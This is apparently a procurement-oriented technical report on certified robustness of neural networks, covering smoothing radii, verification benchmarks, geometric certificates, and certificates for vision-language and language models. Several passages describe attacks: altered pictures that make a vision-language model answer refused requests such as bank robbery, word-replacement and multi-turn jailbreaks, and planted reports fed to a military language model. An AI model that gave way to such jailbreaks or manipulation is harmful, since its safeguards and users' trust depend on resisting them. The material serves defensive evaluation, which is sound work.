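Turning a single pixel from black to white changes each of its three colour values by 1, so the change has a length of √3, or about 1.73. Doing this to three pixels gives a length of 3.0, the largest radius in the table. A truck that covers 20 by 10 pixels of an aerial photograph accounts for 600 colour values. If its crew throws a tarpaulin over it that changes each value by half the brightness range, the change has a length of 0.5√600, or about 12.2, about four times the largest radius.

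The same radius allows larger changes per pixel in a smaller image. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values (32 by 32 pixels in three colours), so a radius of 1.0 covers a shift of 4.6 grey levels in every value. This helps to explain why FT-CADIS certified 60.1 per cent of ImageNet images at that radius but only 39.9 per cent of CIFAR-10 images, although ImageNet has 100 times as many categories.

The size of the target in the picture also limits the radius, whatever the method, because certified regions with different labels cannot overlap. For example, two photographs might be identical except that one shows a truck and the other a bus, each covering 10 by 5 pixels. If each of the 150 colour values in that area differs by a fifth of the brightness range, the photographs are 0.2√150, or about 2.4, apart. If a classifier labels both correctly, at least one of them has a certified radius of no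 more than about 1.2.

ImageNet and CIFAR-10 consist mainly of everyday photographs in which the object fills much of the frame. Results on these datasets are therefore a poor guide to what a supplier can achieve on aerial, infrared or radar images, and a ministry should ask for certified accuracy on images from its own sensors.

### Limits on the largest single change

A contract may instead set an ℓ∞ limit. An ℓ2 radius R covers ℓ∞ changes smaller than R/√d, where d is the number of values in the image, because shifting every value by t makes a change of ℓ2 length t√d. For a 224 by 224 colour image, the table's radii of 0.5 to 3.0 become ℓ∞ limits of 0.33 to 1.97 grey levels.

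For Gaussian smoothing, no conversion can give an ℓ∞ radius larger than R/√d. Shifting every value by R/√d already produces a change of ℓ2 length R, and the vote alone guarantees nothing beyond that. Theorists proved in 2020 that the largest ℓ∞ radius smoothing can certify also shrinks in proportion to 1/√d for other noise drawn independently for each value. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) states that the simple conversion from Gaussian ℓ2 guarantees gives the best ℓ∞ results from smoothing.

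Certifying a limit of 8/255 on an image of this size would take an ℓ2 radius of 12.2. Even if the model gave all 100,000 noisy copies the same label, the noise level σ would have to be about 3.2, more than three times the full range from black to white. At σ = 2.0, the methods that Shpilevskiy and colleagues tested already failed on about two thirds of the images.

For ℓ∞ limits of several grey levels, the better evidence comes from certified training and bound propagation, mostly on small images. Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2025), in *CTBENCH*, retrained the main methods under equal conditions and tuned each one carefully. On CIFAR-10 with a limit of 2/255, interval training alone reached a certified accuracy of 56.0 per cent, and the newer MTL-IBP, which combines interval bounds with attacks, reached 64.4 per cent. With a limit of 8/255, their certified accuracies were almost equal, at 35.3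 and 35.4 per cent, but MTL-IBP had a higher clean accuracy, at 54.3 per cent compared with 48.5.

Later methods use distillation, in which a "student" network learns to imitate a "teacher". Here the teacher is adversarially trained, meaning it was trained on attacked images without aiming for a proof. In *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, De Palma (2026) trains the student to copy the teacher's internal features. AD-CERT, the method in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, copies the teacher's output probabilities instead and reached 65.1 per cent at 2/255 and 35.8 per cent at 8/255. SortNet, a specialised Lipschitz-bounded network, still does better at 8/255, with 40.4 per cent.

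Smoothing can compete with these methods when the limit is small. On CIFAR-10, an ℓ∞ limit of 2/255 corresponds to an ℓ2 length of 0.43. FT-CADIS certified 68.0 per cent of a sample of 1,000 images at a radius of 0.5, which covers that limit. It labelled 87.9 per cent correctly at a radius of zero, whereas AD-CERT's clean accuracy was 79.2 per cent. FT-CADIS has the advantage of starting from a much larger classifier trained on many more pictures, but its guarantee has a small chance of being wrong. At 8/255 the required length is 1.74, and FT-CADIS certified only 23.5 per cent at 1.5. A ministry that writes an ℓ∞ limit into a contract should therefore let suppliers offer a converted ℓ2 certificate if the limit is only one or two grey levels.

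### Proof and attack on the same networks

The next table compares certified accuracy with accuracy under AutoAttack for certified networks and their adversarially trained teachers, which have the same seven-layer architecture. The last two rows come from De Palma, and the others come from the paper on AD-CERT. TinyImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 categories and 64-by-64-pixel images.

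| Images and ℓ∞ limit | Network | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under attack (%) | Certified accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Certified | 79.2 | 68.4 | 65.1 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Teacher | 88.7 | 72.4 | about 0 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Certified | 53.7 | 36.7 | 35.8 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Teacher | 73.6 | 42.0 | about 0 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Certified | 40.1 | 31.1 | 28.2 |
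| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Teacher | 46.8 | 33.2 | about 0 |
| ImageNet at 64 by 64 pixels, 1/255 | Certified | 28.6 | 18.4 | 14.1 |
| ImageNet at 64 by 64 pixels, 1/255 | Teacher | 40.3 | 25.3 | 0 |

The certified networks' proven accuracy is close to their accuracy under attack. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, fewer than 1 per cent of the images are neither proved safe nor successfully attacked. On the reduced ImageNet images, this share rises to about 4 per cent. A buyer of such a network knows its true robust accuracy on the test images almost exactly, and a new attack within the limit could lower the accuracy under attack only slightly.

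The teachers' true figures are far less certain. "About 0" in the table means that a verifier proved robustness on none of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each, not that every image is vulnerable. When De Palma ran a verifier on the first 500 test images, it proved robustness on 17.4 per cent of them for a TinyImageNet teacher, but only 1.2 per cent for a CIFAR-10 teacher at 2/255 and none at 8/255. The true figure for the CIFAR-10 teacher at 8/255 could be almost anywhere between zero and 42 per cent.

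Smoothed classifiers seem to have a wider gap between what is proven and what attacks find than the certified networks in the table. The certificate-guided attack on CIFAR-10 described earlier typically succeeded only with changes well beyond the certified radius. The gap exists partly because better attacks are possible and partly because the vote alone is not enough to prove all of the classifier's robustness.

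### What provability costs

On these figures, making a network's robustness provable does reduce how well it withstands actual attacks. The certified networks' accuracy is 2 to 7 points lower than their teachers' under attack and 7 to 20 points lower on clean images. The gap under attack is largest on the reduced ImageNet images, the hardest of the four tests.

The size of the loss depends heavily on which training method is used for comparison. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, Mao and colleagues measured 36.0 per cent accuracy under attack for MTL-IBP, almost the same as the 35.9 per cent for a network trained against projected gradient descent. A newer adversarial training method on the same architecture reached 42.5 per cent. A supplier could therefore understate the loss from certification by choosing a weak method for comparison.

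Adversarial training can also do far better than it does with a seven-layer network. Much larger networks, trained with millions of generated images, have kept more than 70 per cent accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, nearly twice that of the certified network in the table. Much of this difference comes from network size and training data rather than from the proof, but a buyer who insists on a deterministic proof gives up the whole difference, because nobody has yet certified such networks at 8/255 with comparable accuracy.

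Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on how well accuracy under attack holds up as attacks improve. Mao and colleagues cite evidence that networks trained against projected gradient descent withstand strong attacks, but the paper on AD-CERT warns that such networks often fall short against stronger or adaptive ones. At 8/255, future attacks would have to break another 6 per cent of the images before the teacher in the table fell below its certified student's guaranteed accuracy. A network with 70 per cent accuracy under attack would have to lose about half of that to fall below the same guarantee.

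Clean accuracy matters too, since an opponent will not interfere with every picture. In the worst case, an attacker at 8/255 can fool the CIFAR-10 teacher on every attacked image. If a share q of all images is attacked, the teacher's overall accuracy is then 73.6(1 − q) per cent, while the certified network's is at least 53.7(1 − q) + 35.8q per cent. On these figures, the certified network is more accurate only when q exceeds about 36 per cent. But this calculation counts all errors equally, and an enemy would choose the pictures that matter most. For a drone that sees thousands of harmless scenes and a few missile launchers, the threshold could be much lower.

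Mao and colleagues found that certified networks share many of their mistakes, so a second one bought as a safeguard would often be wrong about the same pictures as the first.

### Why the average radius is a bad contract figure

Sun and colleagues recommend abandoning the average certified radius as a metric for randomized smoothing. This metric, which is popular among researchers, is the mean radius over all test images, with a wrong label counting as zero. It might appeal to a programme office that prefers one number to a table of radii.

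A constant classifier, such as one that always answers "no target", can reach any average radius if the tester draws enough noisy copies of each image. It gives every copy the same label, so the lower confidence bound on its vote share approaches 1 as the number of copies N grows. The radius for each correctly labelled image is σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/N)), which rises slowly but without limit. With N = 100,000 and α = 0.001, it is about 3.8σ.

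Sun and colleagues compare this useless classifier with a far better one on a test with two equally common categories. The better classifier gives the correct label on 90 per cent of the noisy copies of every image. With σ = 1, the useless classifier has the higher average radius at N = 50 samples (0.565 against 0.544), the better one leads at N = 100 (0.756 against 0.750), and the useless one leads again from N = 200 onwards. A supplier could therefore change the ranking by changing the number of samples.

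The average also gives disproportionate weight to progress on easy images. With σ = 1, raising the vote share p from 0.99 to 0.999 increases an image's radius from 2.3 to 3.0. Raising p from 0 to 0.76 adds the same 0.7, even though it turns a complete failure into a correct answer. Any improvement that leaves p below 0.5 does not change the average.

Sun and colleagues deliberately exploited average radius to show how it can affect training. They discarded difficult images partway through training, showed the network easy ones more often and pushed the vote shares of the easy images as close to 1 as possible. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 1.0, the average radius rose from 0.534 to 0.844, higher than for any method they compared. The gain was partly real, since certified accuracy at a radius of 2.0 rose from 6.0 to 20.6 per cent, but the share of images labelled correctly at a radius of zero fell from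 51.5 to 42.0 per cent. A supplier paid by average radius would have the same reason to neglect half-hidden trucks and concentrate on trucks parked in the open.

The problem affects much of the published evidence a supplier might cite. Sun and colleagues reviewed papers from leading conferences between 2020 and 2024 and found ten that customised their models and claimed a new record. Seven of them based the claim on the average radius alone, without an improvement at every radius.

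For fixed N and α, they recommend reporting the best certified accuracy at each radius across all values of σ. That suits researchers comparing training methods, but a ministry buys one model, so its contract should require certified accuracy at each stated radius from that same model, with σ, N and α fixed in advance.

For comparisons across different test settings, they recommend publishing the distribution of vote shares, measured with a large N such as 100,000. One model is better than another if, for every threshold between 0.5 and 1, a larger share of its images reaches that threshold. For a contract, only images the model labels correctly should count towards these shares. A buyer can then read certified accuracy at any radius r from the distribution, because an image is certified at r when the lower bound on its vote share exceeds Φ(r/σ). With σ = 0.5, that threshold is 84.1 per cent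 for a radius of 0.5, 97.7 per cent for 1.0 and 99.87 per cent for 1.5.

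## Whether proof methods keep up with model size

Most of the deterministic proofs in the previous section were for seven-layer networks on small images, while randomized smoothing certified much larger classifiers on full ImageNet photographs. Bound propagation has to track every value inside the network, so the computation grows with the network. Smoothing only counts the model's outputs, and its formula includes nothing else about the model.

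### What grows in a bound-propagation proof

Memory is often the first limit. Linear relaxation bounds each neuron by a function of the input and needs a coefficient for every input value. For a layer of 100,000 neurons and a 224 by 224 colour image, the full table of coefficients has 15 billion entries and takes up about 60 gigabytes. Verifiers can avoid storing all of it, but the memory they need still grows in the same basic way. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) estimates that a network with d layers of h neurons each needs room for about (d + C)h² numbers, where C is the number of coefficient tables in memory at once, so doubling the width quadruples the memory.

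The limits also become looser with depth. In an example from Vorobyov and Ilyushin, a layer takes two inputs between −1 and 1 and outputs their sum and their difference. A second layer adds those two outputs, which gives twice the first input, a number between −2 and 2. Interval arithmetic treats the two outputs as independent and gives −4 to 4. After ten layers that each take the sum and difference, the true range is −32 to 32, but the intervals run from −1,024 to 1,024. Linear relaxation would give the exact range because this example contains no ReLUs. In a real network, each unstable neuron adds some slack, which later layers can magnify.

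When the limits are too loose, the verifier has to split the problem into cases, and a wider network usually has more unstable neurons to split. If the network has few inputs, it is easier to split the input ranges instead. Halving each of five ranges gives 32 cases, whereas halving each of the 3,072 ranges of a CIFAR-10 image gives a number of cases with 925 digits.

Transformers, the design behind today's language models, add a further difficulty because their attention layers multiply uncertain values by each other, while ordinary layers multiply them by fixed weights. If two numbers are each known to within 10 per cent, their product is known only to within about 20 per cent.

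### The 2026 verification competition

The annual verification competition is the best public record of what these methods can handle. Each instance consists of a network, a property to prove or refute, and a time limit. The proposer of each set of instances chooses the time limits, which should total no more than six hours per set. Teams choose among three types of rented machine, and ten of the 13 verifiers in 2026 used the type with a single graphics processor and 24 gigabytes of graphics memory. Verifiers get no bonus for speed. The best verifier on each set scores 100 and the others score in proportion, so a set of 18 instances counts as much as one of 1,080.

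The winner, α,β-CROWN, scored 2,344 out of 2,400 in the main track and solved 94 per cent of the track's 3,373 instances. An instance counts as solved if the verifier proves the property or finds a counterexample. Vibecheck came second with 2,279, followed by PyRAT with 1,814 and NeuralSAT with 1,726. The table shows the winner's results on six sets, as Ladner and colleagues report them.

| Networks | Parameters | Input values | Instances | Proved | Refuted | Solved (%) |
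|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 100 |
| Image generators | 0.5 to 68 million | 5 | 21 | 8 | 12 | 95.2 |
| Vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 61.5 |
| ResNets, CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 127 | 33 | 80.0 |
| ResNet, TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 200 | 139 | 38 | 88.5 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 18 | 0 | 100 |

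The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The verifier solved nearly all the instances on image generators with up to 68 million parameters, because only five input numbers could vary. It failed on more than a third of the instances on vision transformers about a thousandth of that size, although the permitted change was only one brightness step. Those transformers have two or three layers, and their designers simplified them to make verification feasible.

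VGG-16, an image classifier from 2014, is the largest network in the competition. The perfect score on it shows that a verifier can process a network of this size, but it does not give a certified accuracy at a radius that a buyer might want. The VGG-16 set has only 18 instances, with an average of 20 minutes for each, and some of them let the attacker change only a single pixel. The largest input, in a set from Collins Aerospace, has 1.2 million values. The leading verifiers solved all six instances in that set by finding counterexamples, so it contains no proof at that size.

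The shares for the ResNets and transformers understate how well the verifiers would do on ordinary test images, because the α,β-CROWN team, which proposed these sets, left out images that a basic method could already certify. The remaining images needed branching, which means splitting a problem into parts. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entrant that calculates bounds but never branches, proved nothing on either ResNet set.

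Another entrant, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer instances. That set contains almost no known counterexamples, so it would not expose a verifier that wrongly reports instances as proven. ACT gave ten wrong answers on other sets and solved only 24.5 per cent of the CIFAR-100 instances, so a buyer should treat its perfect score with caution.

The largest problems did not grow between 2025 and 2026. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists the same 138-million-parameter network, VGG-16, and the same maximum of 1.2 million input values as in 2026, along with ResNets and transformers of the same sizes. VGG-16 has been in the competition since 2022 and the transformers since 2023. The CIFAR-100 set became easier after 2022 because the α,β-CROWN team kept only the two medium-sized networks of the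 original four.

A new set in 2026 gives more direct evidence about size. Konstantin Kaulen, one of the organisers, ran α,β-CROWN on networks trained to be certifiable, using 10,000 test images for each network and a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. For CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ limit of 2/255, a wider version of the standard seven-layer network had higher clean accuracy than the standard one (85.4 per cent compared with 83.5) but lower certified accuracy (60.3 per cent compared with 66.0). The verifier ran out of time on 14.3 per cent of images for the wider network and 6.6 per cent for the standard one. If all the unfinished images were robust, certified accuracy would be 74.6 per cent for the wider network and 72.6 per cent for the standard one. The wider network may therefore be more robust, but a contract that counts only completed proofs would favour the standard one.

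Width did not always have this effect. At 8/255 the verifier ran out of time on about 1.3 per cent of images for both versions, and on TinyImageNet the wider network had slightly higher certified accuracy despite more unfinished proofs.

### Spreading a proof over several processors

Developers train large models by dividing them among many graphics processors. In June 2026, Vorobyov and Ilyushin applied two versions of this technique to verification, using two processors with 48 gigabytes of memory each.

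The first version divides both the weights and the coefficient tables across processors. The test network had 4,096 inputs and a single hidden layer of 262,144 neurons, giving it just over a billion weights. Memory use fell from 26.8 gigabytes on one processor to 13.5 gigabytes on each of two. The network is very large for this field, but it has the simplest possible structure and already fit on one processor.

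Dividing deeper networks this way loosened the bounds, because the program falls back on interval arithmetic for some layers. On small digit classifiers with 256 neurons per layer, the lower limit on the scores barely changed for networks with two layers. It was off by about 6 with four layers and by 792 with six, and the six-layer limit is far too loose to be useful.

The second version divides only the stored weights among processors and reassembles each layer when the calculation reaches it. It gives the same bounds as one processor, and it reduced peak memory by 34 to 39 per cent on wide networks. This saving disappeared in a full proof with branching, because the verifier then has to store an adjustable slope for each unstable neuron in each of thousands of cases. For one digit classifier, the weights took up 1.5 megabytes and the slopes about 1.5 gigabytes.

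Vorobyov and Ilyushin also ran this version on the larger CIFAR-100 ResNet and on one of the competition's small transformers. The experiments showed that the method works on these designs, but both networks already ran on a single processor, so the results did not extend the range of networks that anyone can verify. They name dividing the slopes as the priority for future work.

### Smoothing and large pretrained models

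The smoothing proof assumes nothing about the base classifier except its vote share p, so the formula R = σΦ⁻¹(p) is the same for a thousand parameters or a trillion. A larger model needs more compute per vote but not more votes. A model that classifies noisy images correctly more often has a larger certified radius. With σ = 0.5, raising p from 0.8 to 0.95 increases the radius from 0.42 to 0.82.

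The ImageNet results fit this explanation. Certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 rose from 49 per cent in 2019 to 71.1 per cent in 2023, when Carlini and colleagues combined a pretrained denoiser with a much larger pretrained classifier. Neither model was built for certification, so the result shows that smoothing can benefit from general progress in AI. The comparison does not isolate the effect of size, because the training data and the denoising method also changed.

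A stronger classifier cannot recover information that the noise has destroyed, as Shpilevskiy and colleagues' poor results at σ = 2.0 showed. Larger models have therefore raised certified accuracy at radii that were already certifiable but have done much less to extend the radius.

Lipschitz-bounded networks can also have more than a billion parameters, but developers have to build in the Lipschitz bound from the start, so the method cannot certify an existing language model.

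### Certificates for vision-language models

A vision-language model takes a picture and a text prompt and replies in text. Smoothing needs a vote among the model's replies to noisy copies of the picture, but a hundred copies may produce a hundred differently worded replies. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (Seferis, Wu and colleagues, 2025) solves this by having a second model, the judge, sort the replies into classes. The classes can be "harmful" and "harmless", a fixed list of robot commands such as "move forward" and "open gripper", or groups of replies that mean the same thing. The method adds noise to the picture but keeps the prompt fixed, and the usual smoothing formula gives an ℓ2 radius for the picture.

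Seferis and colleagues tested the first option on LLaVA 1.6, an open vision-language model, with Google's Gemma 2 as the judge. Earlier researchers had found that an altered picture could make such models answer requests they would normally refuse, such as how to rob a bank. With noise of σ = 0.5, the average radii were similar to those for image classifiers. For at least one request, the model gave mostly harmful replies to the noisy pictures, so the team could not certify a refusal.

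Each vote requires a complete reply, so they also studied how few votes would do. For a typical well-performing model, the average radius with n votes is roughly

1 − 1.64z/√n

times the radius with unlimited votes, where z is about 3.3 for a failure probability of 0.001. This gives 46 per cent for 100 votes and 95 per cent for 10,000. In the experiment, 100 votes produced about half the radius that 10,000 did. On four data-centre graphics processors, 100 votes took 2.8 seconds and 1,000 took about 38.

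The judge makes mistakes, and the certificate has to allow for them. If it misclassifies a share ε of replies of either kind, and q is the lower bound on the share it calls harmless, the true share is at least

(q − ε) / (1 − 2ε)

When q is above one half, this is never less than q, so Seferis and colleagues conclude that a buyer can safely use q even without knowing ε, as long as ε is below one half. That conclusion assumes the judge is equally likely to err in both directions. Suppose only 40 per cent of replies are harmless, and the judge passes all of those as well as 40 per cent of the harmful ones. It then passes 64 per cent of all replies, and the procedure certifies a model that usually gives harmful replies. A buyer therefore needs to know both of the judge's error rates, as with any measured attack success rate.

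The first option also certifies only the verdict that most replies would be harmless, not the wording of the reply a user receives. The list of commands is more promising for military use because the certified output is the action itself. Seferis and colleagues described that option but did not test it on a robot.

### What a radius can mean for text

Words, unlike pixels, have no natural scale for small changes. Removing "not" from "do not fire" reverses the command, while a careful paraphrase can change every word and keep the meaning. Seferis and colleagues note that Gaussian noise could be added to a model's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words internally. However, an attacker types words, so a radius in embedding space would still have to be translated into possible changes to the text. They consider finding a suitable kind of noise for prompts an open problem.

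An alternative measure, ℓ0 distance, counts changed words. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) divides the input into a fixed part, which the attacker cannot touch, and a changeable part. The method makes many copies of the input, hides random portions of the changeable part in each, and takes a vote over the copies.

This kind of certificate works by limiting how many votes an attacker can change. Suppose the changeable part has 100 words, each copy shows ten of them, and an attacker replaces five. Each copy has about a 58 per cent chance of containing none of the replaced words, so the attack can affect at most about 42 per cent of the votes. "Refuse" then keeps its majority if it started with more than about 92 per cent. If the attacker replaces seven words, the attack can affect more than half the votes, and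 even a unanimous vote cannot certify resistance. Showing more of the text makes the task easier for the model but weakens the guarantee. If each copy shows half the words, the method cannot certify resistance to even one replacement.

Cheng and colleagues train the model to cope with such fragments. On Llama-3, the success rate of gradient-based attacks fell from 84.2 to 1.2 per cent, while the model kept 94.1 per cent of its usefulness on harmless requests. The 1.2 per cent comes from red-team testing, so it does not show what share of prompts had a certificate or how many words those certificates covered.

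An attacker can also spread a request over several messages, which is the case that *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) addresses. A good guarantee for single messages weakens quickly when extended to a whole conversation. If each message has a 1 per cent chance of breaking through, then without further assumptions the chance that at least one of 20 messages breaks through could be as high as 20 per cent.

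Researchers have also applied bound propagation directly to text models. Ladner and colleagues cite studies from 2019 onwards on attackers who swap words or symbols, and on transformers. The competition's own text set instead tests small add-on classifiers that detect, for example, whether a user is asking if they are talking to a robot. A language model turns each sentence and its paraphrases into points, each described by 30 numbers. The verifier checks whether a classifier with about 4,000 parameters gives the same answer everywhere in the smallest box that contains those points. The two leading verifiers solved all 1,080 instances, with 418 proofs and 662 counterexamples. The proofs do not cover the language model that produced the numbers, or any paraphrase that falls outside the box.

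### A language model in a command system

US Central Command has used a large language model through Maven, the Pentagon's AI platform for intelligence and targeting, according to an August 2026 article in War on the Rocks. No existing bound-propagation method could certify such a model. The transformers that verifiers struggle with in the competition have at most 76,000 parameters, while even a small modern language model has 8 billion, about 100,000 times as many.

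Smoothing could support some narrow claims. If the model had to choose from a short list of answers, such as yes or no on whether a report mentions air defences, a laboratory could certify that replacing up to a few words would not change the choice. If the model also accepted pictures, the laboratory could certify its choice against small pixel changes. In both cases Maven would have to run the voting system, which takes hundreds or thousands of model runs per question.

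These claims would leave out much of what worries a commander. An opponent who can plant a false report in the intelligence feed writes the whole document and is not limited to six words. No certificate shows that a summary is accurate or that the model has weighed conflicting sources correctly. For such open-ended work, acceptance has to rest on red-teaming and on limits to what the system can do without human approval.

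### The optimists' case and the competition's record

Optimists about verification expect today's limits to ease because specifications, software and hardware improve every year. Developments in the competition partly support this view. A new version of its standard format can describe properties that involve several networks at once, and every set in the 2026 main track was available in it. Ladner and colleagues take the format's rapid adoption as a sign that researchers want to verify more complex properties. Some researchers have also begun to develop bounds for GPT-style language models.

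Verification has become much faster on problems of a fixed size. The original ACAS Xu proofs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026 three verifiers solved all 186 instances within a limit of 116 seconds per instance, and the winner took about two seconds on many of them. Verifiers have also become easier to build. Two researchers at Stony Brook University created Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming tool, and it scored within 3 per cent of the winner.

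The record does not show the same progress on larger models, since the biggest networks and inputs stayed the same from 2025 to 2026. The competition is an imperfect test of what is possible, because participants propose and vote on the problems and can attempt only what a single rented processor can handle. Both years offered the same three types of machine, so the results also provide little evidence of what better hardware could do.

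Faster hardware alone is unlikely to close the gap. In the worst case, each unstable neuron doubles the number of combinations to check, so a machine twice as fast can handle only one more unstable neuron in the same time. Better bounds and networks trained to be easy to verify have more potential. A ministry can reasonably require deterministic proofs today for small networks with a few physical inputs. For a large vision or language model, it should not sign a contract that depends on such a proof becoming available before delivery.

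## Proofs against rotation, lighting, blur and physical patches

When a cloud covers the sun, every pixel in a drone's picture gets darker. This is a very large change in ℓ2 distance, but one number, the drop in brightness, describes it. Similarly, an angle describes a rotation and a width describes a blur. Cullen and colleagues warn that certificates based on pixel distance are unlikely to cover rotated or shifted pictures. Other proofs therefore set limits directly on the angle, the brightness shift, or the size of a patch that an attacker can stick on an object.

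### Smoothing over brightness and blur

*TSS* (Li, Rimanic and colleagues, 2020) adapted randomized smoothing to changes of this kind. The smoothed classifier still votes over many copies of a picture, but each copy has its overall brightness shifted by one random amount instead of having separate noise added to each pixel.

The proof works because brightness shifts add up. If an attacker brightens the picture by b and the classifier then adds a random shift ε, the result is the original picture shifted by b + ε. The attacker has only moved the centre of the noise, as in ordinary smoothing, so the same formula applies:

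R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

Here R is a brightness shift. With σ = 0.2 of the pixel range and p = 0.99, R is 0.2 × 2.33, or about 0.47. On a 224 by 224 colour image, that shift has an ℓ2 length of 0.47 × √150,528, or about 180. This is some 60 times the largest radius in the ImageNet results for pixel noise, but the proof covers only shifts that are the same for every pixel. It does not cover a shadow across half a truck or the faint patterns that ordinary attacks produce.

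Li and colleagues define the shift without a ceiling on pixel values. In a real camera, a pixel at pure white cannot get brighter, and darkening the picture later does not restore the lost detail. Shifts therefore do not add up exactly, so a buyer should ask how a supplier's proof treats saturated pixels.

Gaussian blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours. The squared widths of successive blurs add up, so a blur of 3 pixels followed by one of 4 equals a single blur of 5. A blur's width cannot be negative, and Li and colleagues found that exponential noise, which is also never negative, certifies more blur than other noise with the same spread.

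Suppose the classifier draws the squared width from an exponential distribution with mean m. An attacker's blur of squared width α makes values below α impossible and values above it e^(α/m) times as likely. In the worst case, every vote for a wrong label comes from values above α, so the wrong labels' share grows from 1 − p to (1 − p)e^(α/m). The right label keeps its majority as long as this is below one half, which gives

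α < m·ln(1 / (2(1 − p)))

With m = 10 and p = 0.99, the limit is 39, a blur just over 6 pixels wide. The formula for normal noise with the same standard deviation gives 23.

The table shows Li and colleagues' results, in per cent, for 500 ImageNet photographs. The attacks searched for the most damaging setting within each range. The last column is for an ordinary model, which classified 74.4 per cent of the unaltered photographs correctly.

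| Change to the picture | Certified accuracy | Accuracy under attack, same model | Accuracy under attack, ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness, ±40% | 70.0 | 70.4 | 18.4 |
| Brightness and contrast, ±40% each | 61.4 | 68.4 | 0.0 |
| Blur, up to 6 pixels wide | 51.6 | 52.6 | 8.2 |
| Blur up to 3.2 pixels, movement up to 10 pixels, brightness and contrast ±20% | 32.8 | 47.4 | 4.0 |
| Rotation, ±30° | 30.4 | 37.8 | 37.0 |
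| Rotation, ±30°, and brightness, ±20% | 26.8 | 36.8 | 21.2 |
| Scaling, ±30% | 26.4 | 36.4 | 49.8 |

For brightness, only two of the 500 photographs are neither certified nor successfully attacked, and the certified model is far more robust than the ordinary one. For scaling, however, the ordinary model withstands attacks on 13 per cent more of the photographs than the certified one, so a buyer who insisted on a proof against scaling would get a less robust model. These figures are about five years old, but no newer certificates for blur or combined changes on full-size ImageNet photographs appear to have replaced them.

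### Why rotation and scaling are harder

A rotated pixel usually lands between the points of the image grid, so software interpolates, computing each new pixel as a weighted average of the four nearest original pixels. Each interpolation loses a little detail, so two rotations of 15° do not give the same picture as one rotation of 30°. Scaling has the same problem, so the simple argument for brightness fails for both.

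Li and colleagues get around this by sampling closely spaced angles across the range. At each angle they rotate the picture and use ordinary pixel noise to certify an ℓ2 radius. They then calculate an upper limit on how far the picture at any in-between angle can be from the picture at the nearest sampled angle. If that limit is smaller than every radius, and all the labels agree, the proof covers the whole range. A range of ±30° with an angle every tenth of a degree needs 601 certificates, and the proof fails if any one of them fails. Because the corners leave the frame as the picture rotates, the method also blacks out everything outside the largest circle that fits in the picture, which would remove a truck in a corner.

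DeepG (Balunović et al., 2019) handles interpolation without sampling noise, so its guarantee has no failure probability. As a picture turns, the value of each pixel follows a curve. DeepG uses a sample of angles to fit one straight line below the curve and one above it. The curve could still cross a line between samples, so DeepG moves each line outwards by a safety margin. Suppose the gap between curve and line can change by at most 0.5 of the pixel range per degree. If DeepG checks the middle of every 0.1° step and finds the line on the correct side each time, a margin of 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025 is enough. Bound propagation then tests whether the label stays the same for every picture between the lines.

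Li and colleagues report that on CIFAR-10, DeepG certified 62.5 per cent of images for rotations of ±10° but only 10.6 per cent for ±30°. TSS certified 70.6 per cent for ±10° and 63.6 per cent for ±30°, though each certificate has a small chance of being wrong.

*Certified geometric robustness* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2026) presents Super-DeepG, a tool that makes the deterministic proofs much faster by replacing DeepG's slow optimisation steps with formulas that run on a graphics processor. The team, from Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, wants to verify networks that detect runways during landing. In a test on 100 CIFAR-10 images with rotations of ±10°, both tools certified 65 per cent, but Super-DeepG took 1.9 seconds per image and DeepG took 2,390. Part of the speedup comes from the hardware, since DeepG cannot use a graphics processor.

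Super-DeepG also certified 18 per cent of 100 TinyImageNet images for rotations of ±5°, using a network that nobody had trained to withstand rotation.

*Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (2024) follows each curve more closely by using several line segments. For handwritten digits, with a rotation range of ±30° divided into steps of 6°, it certified 91 per cent of images and Super-DeepG certified 86 per cent. But with steps of 1°, Super-DeepG certified 98 per cent and still took less time than the 2024 method. A contract should therefore fix the total range and let the supplier choose how to divide it.

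### Camera motion and viewpoint

Moving a camera changes a picture in ways that rotating a stored image does not. As a drone flies past a runway, the near end grows in the picture and the far end shrinks. Earlier researchers used smoothing to certify models against camera motion, but they needed a three-dimensional model of the scene.

*Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (Durand, Gariel and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by assuming that the scene is flat. An exact formula, called a homography, relates two pictures of a flat surface taken from different positions. It gives each pixel's value as a function of the camera's position and angle, so the team could extend the 2024 line-fitting method to homographies.

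Their certified figures are low. For handwritten digits, they certified 76 per cent of images when the camera could turn sideways by up to 1°, 25 per cent at 5° and none at 10°. Durand and colleagues also tested a classifier that tells a pilot whether the runway is visible. They certified 16 per cent of its test images for camera movements of 10 centimetres and 1 per cent for turns of 1°. Its developers had not trained it for robustness. A supplier who did so could probably get more images certified, but nobody has shown how many more.

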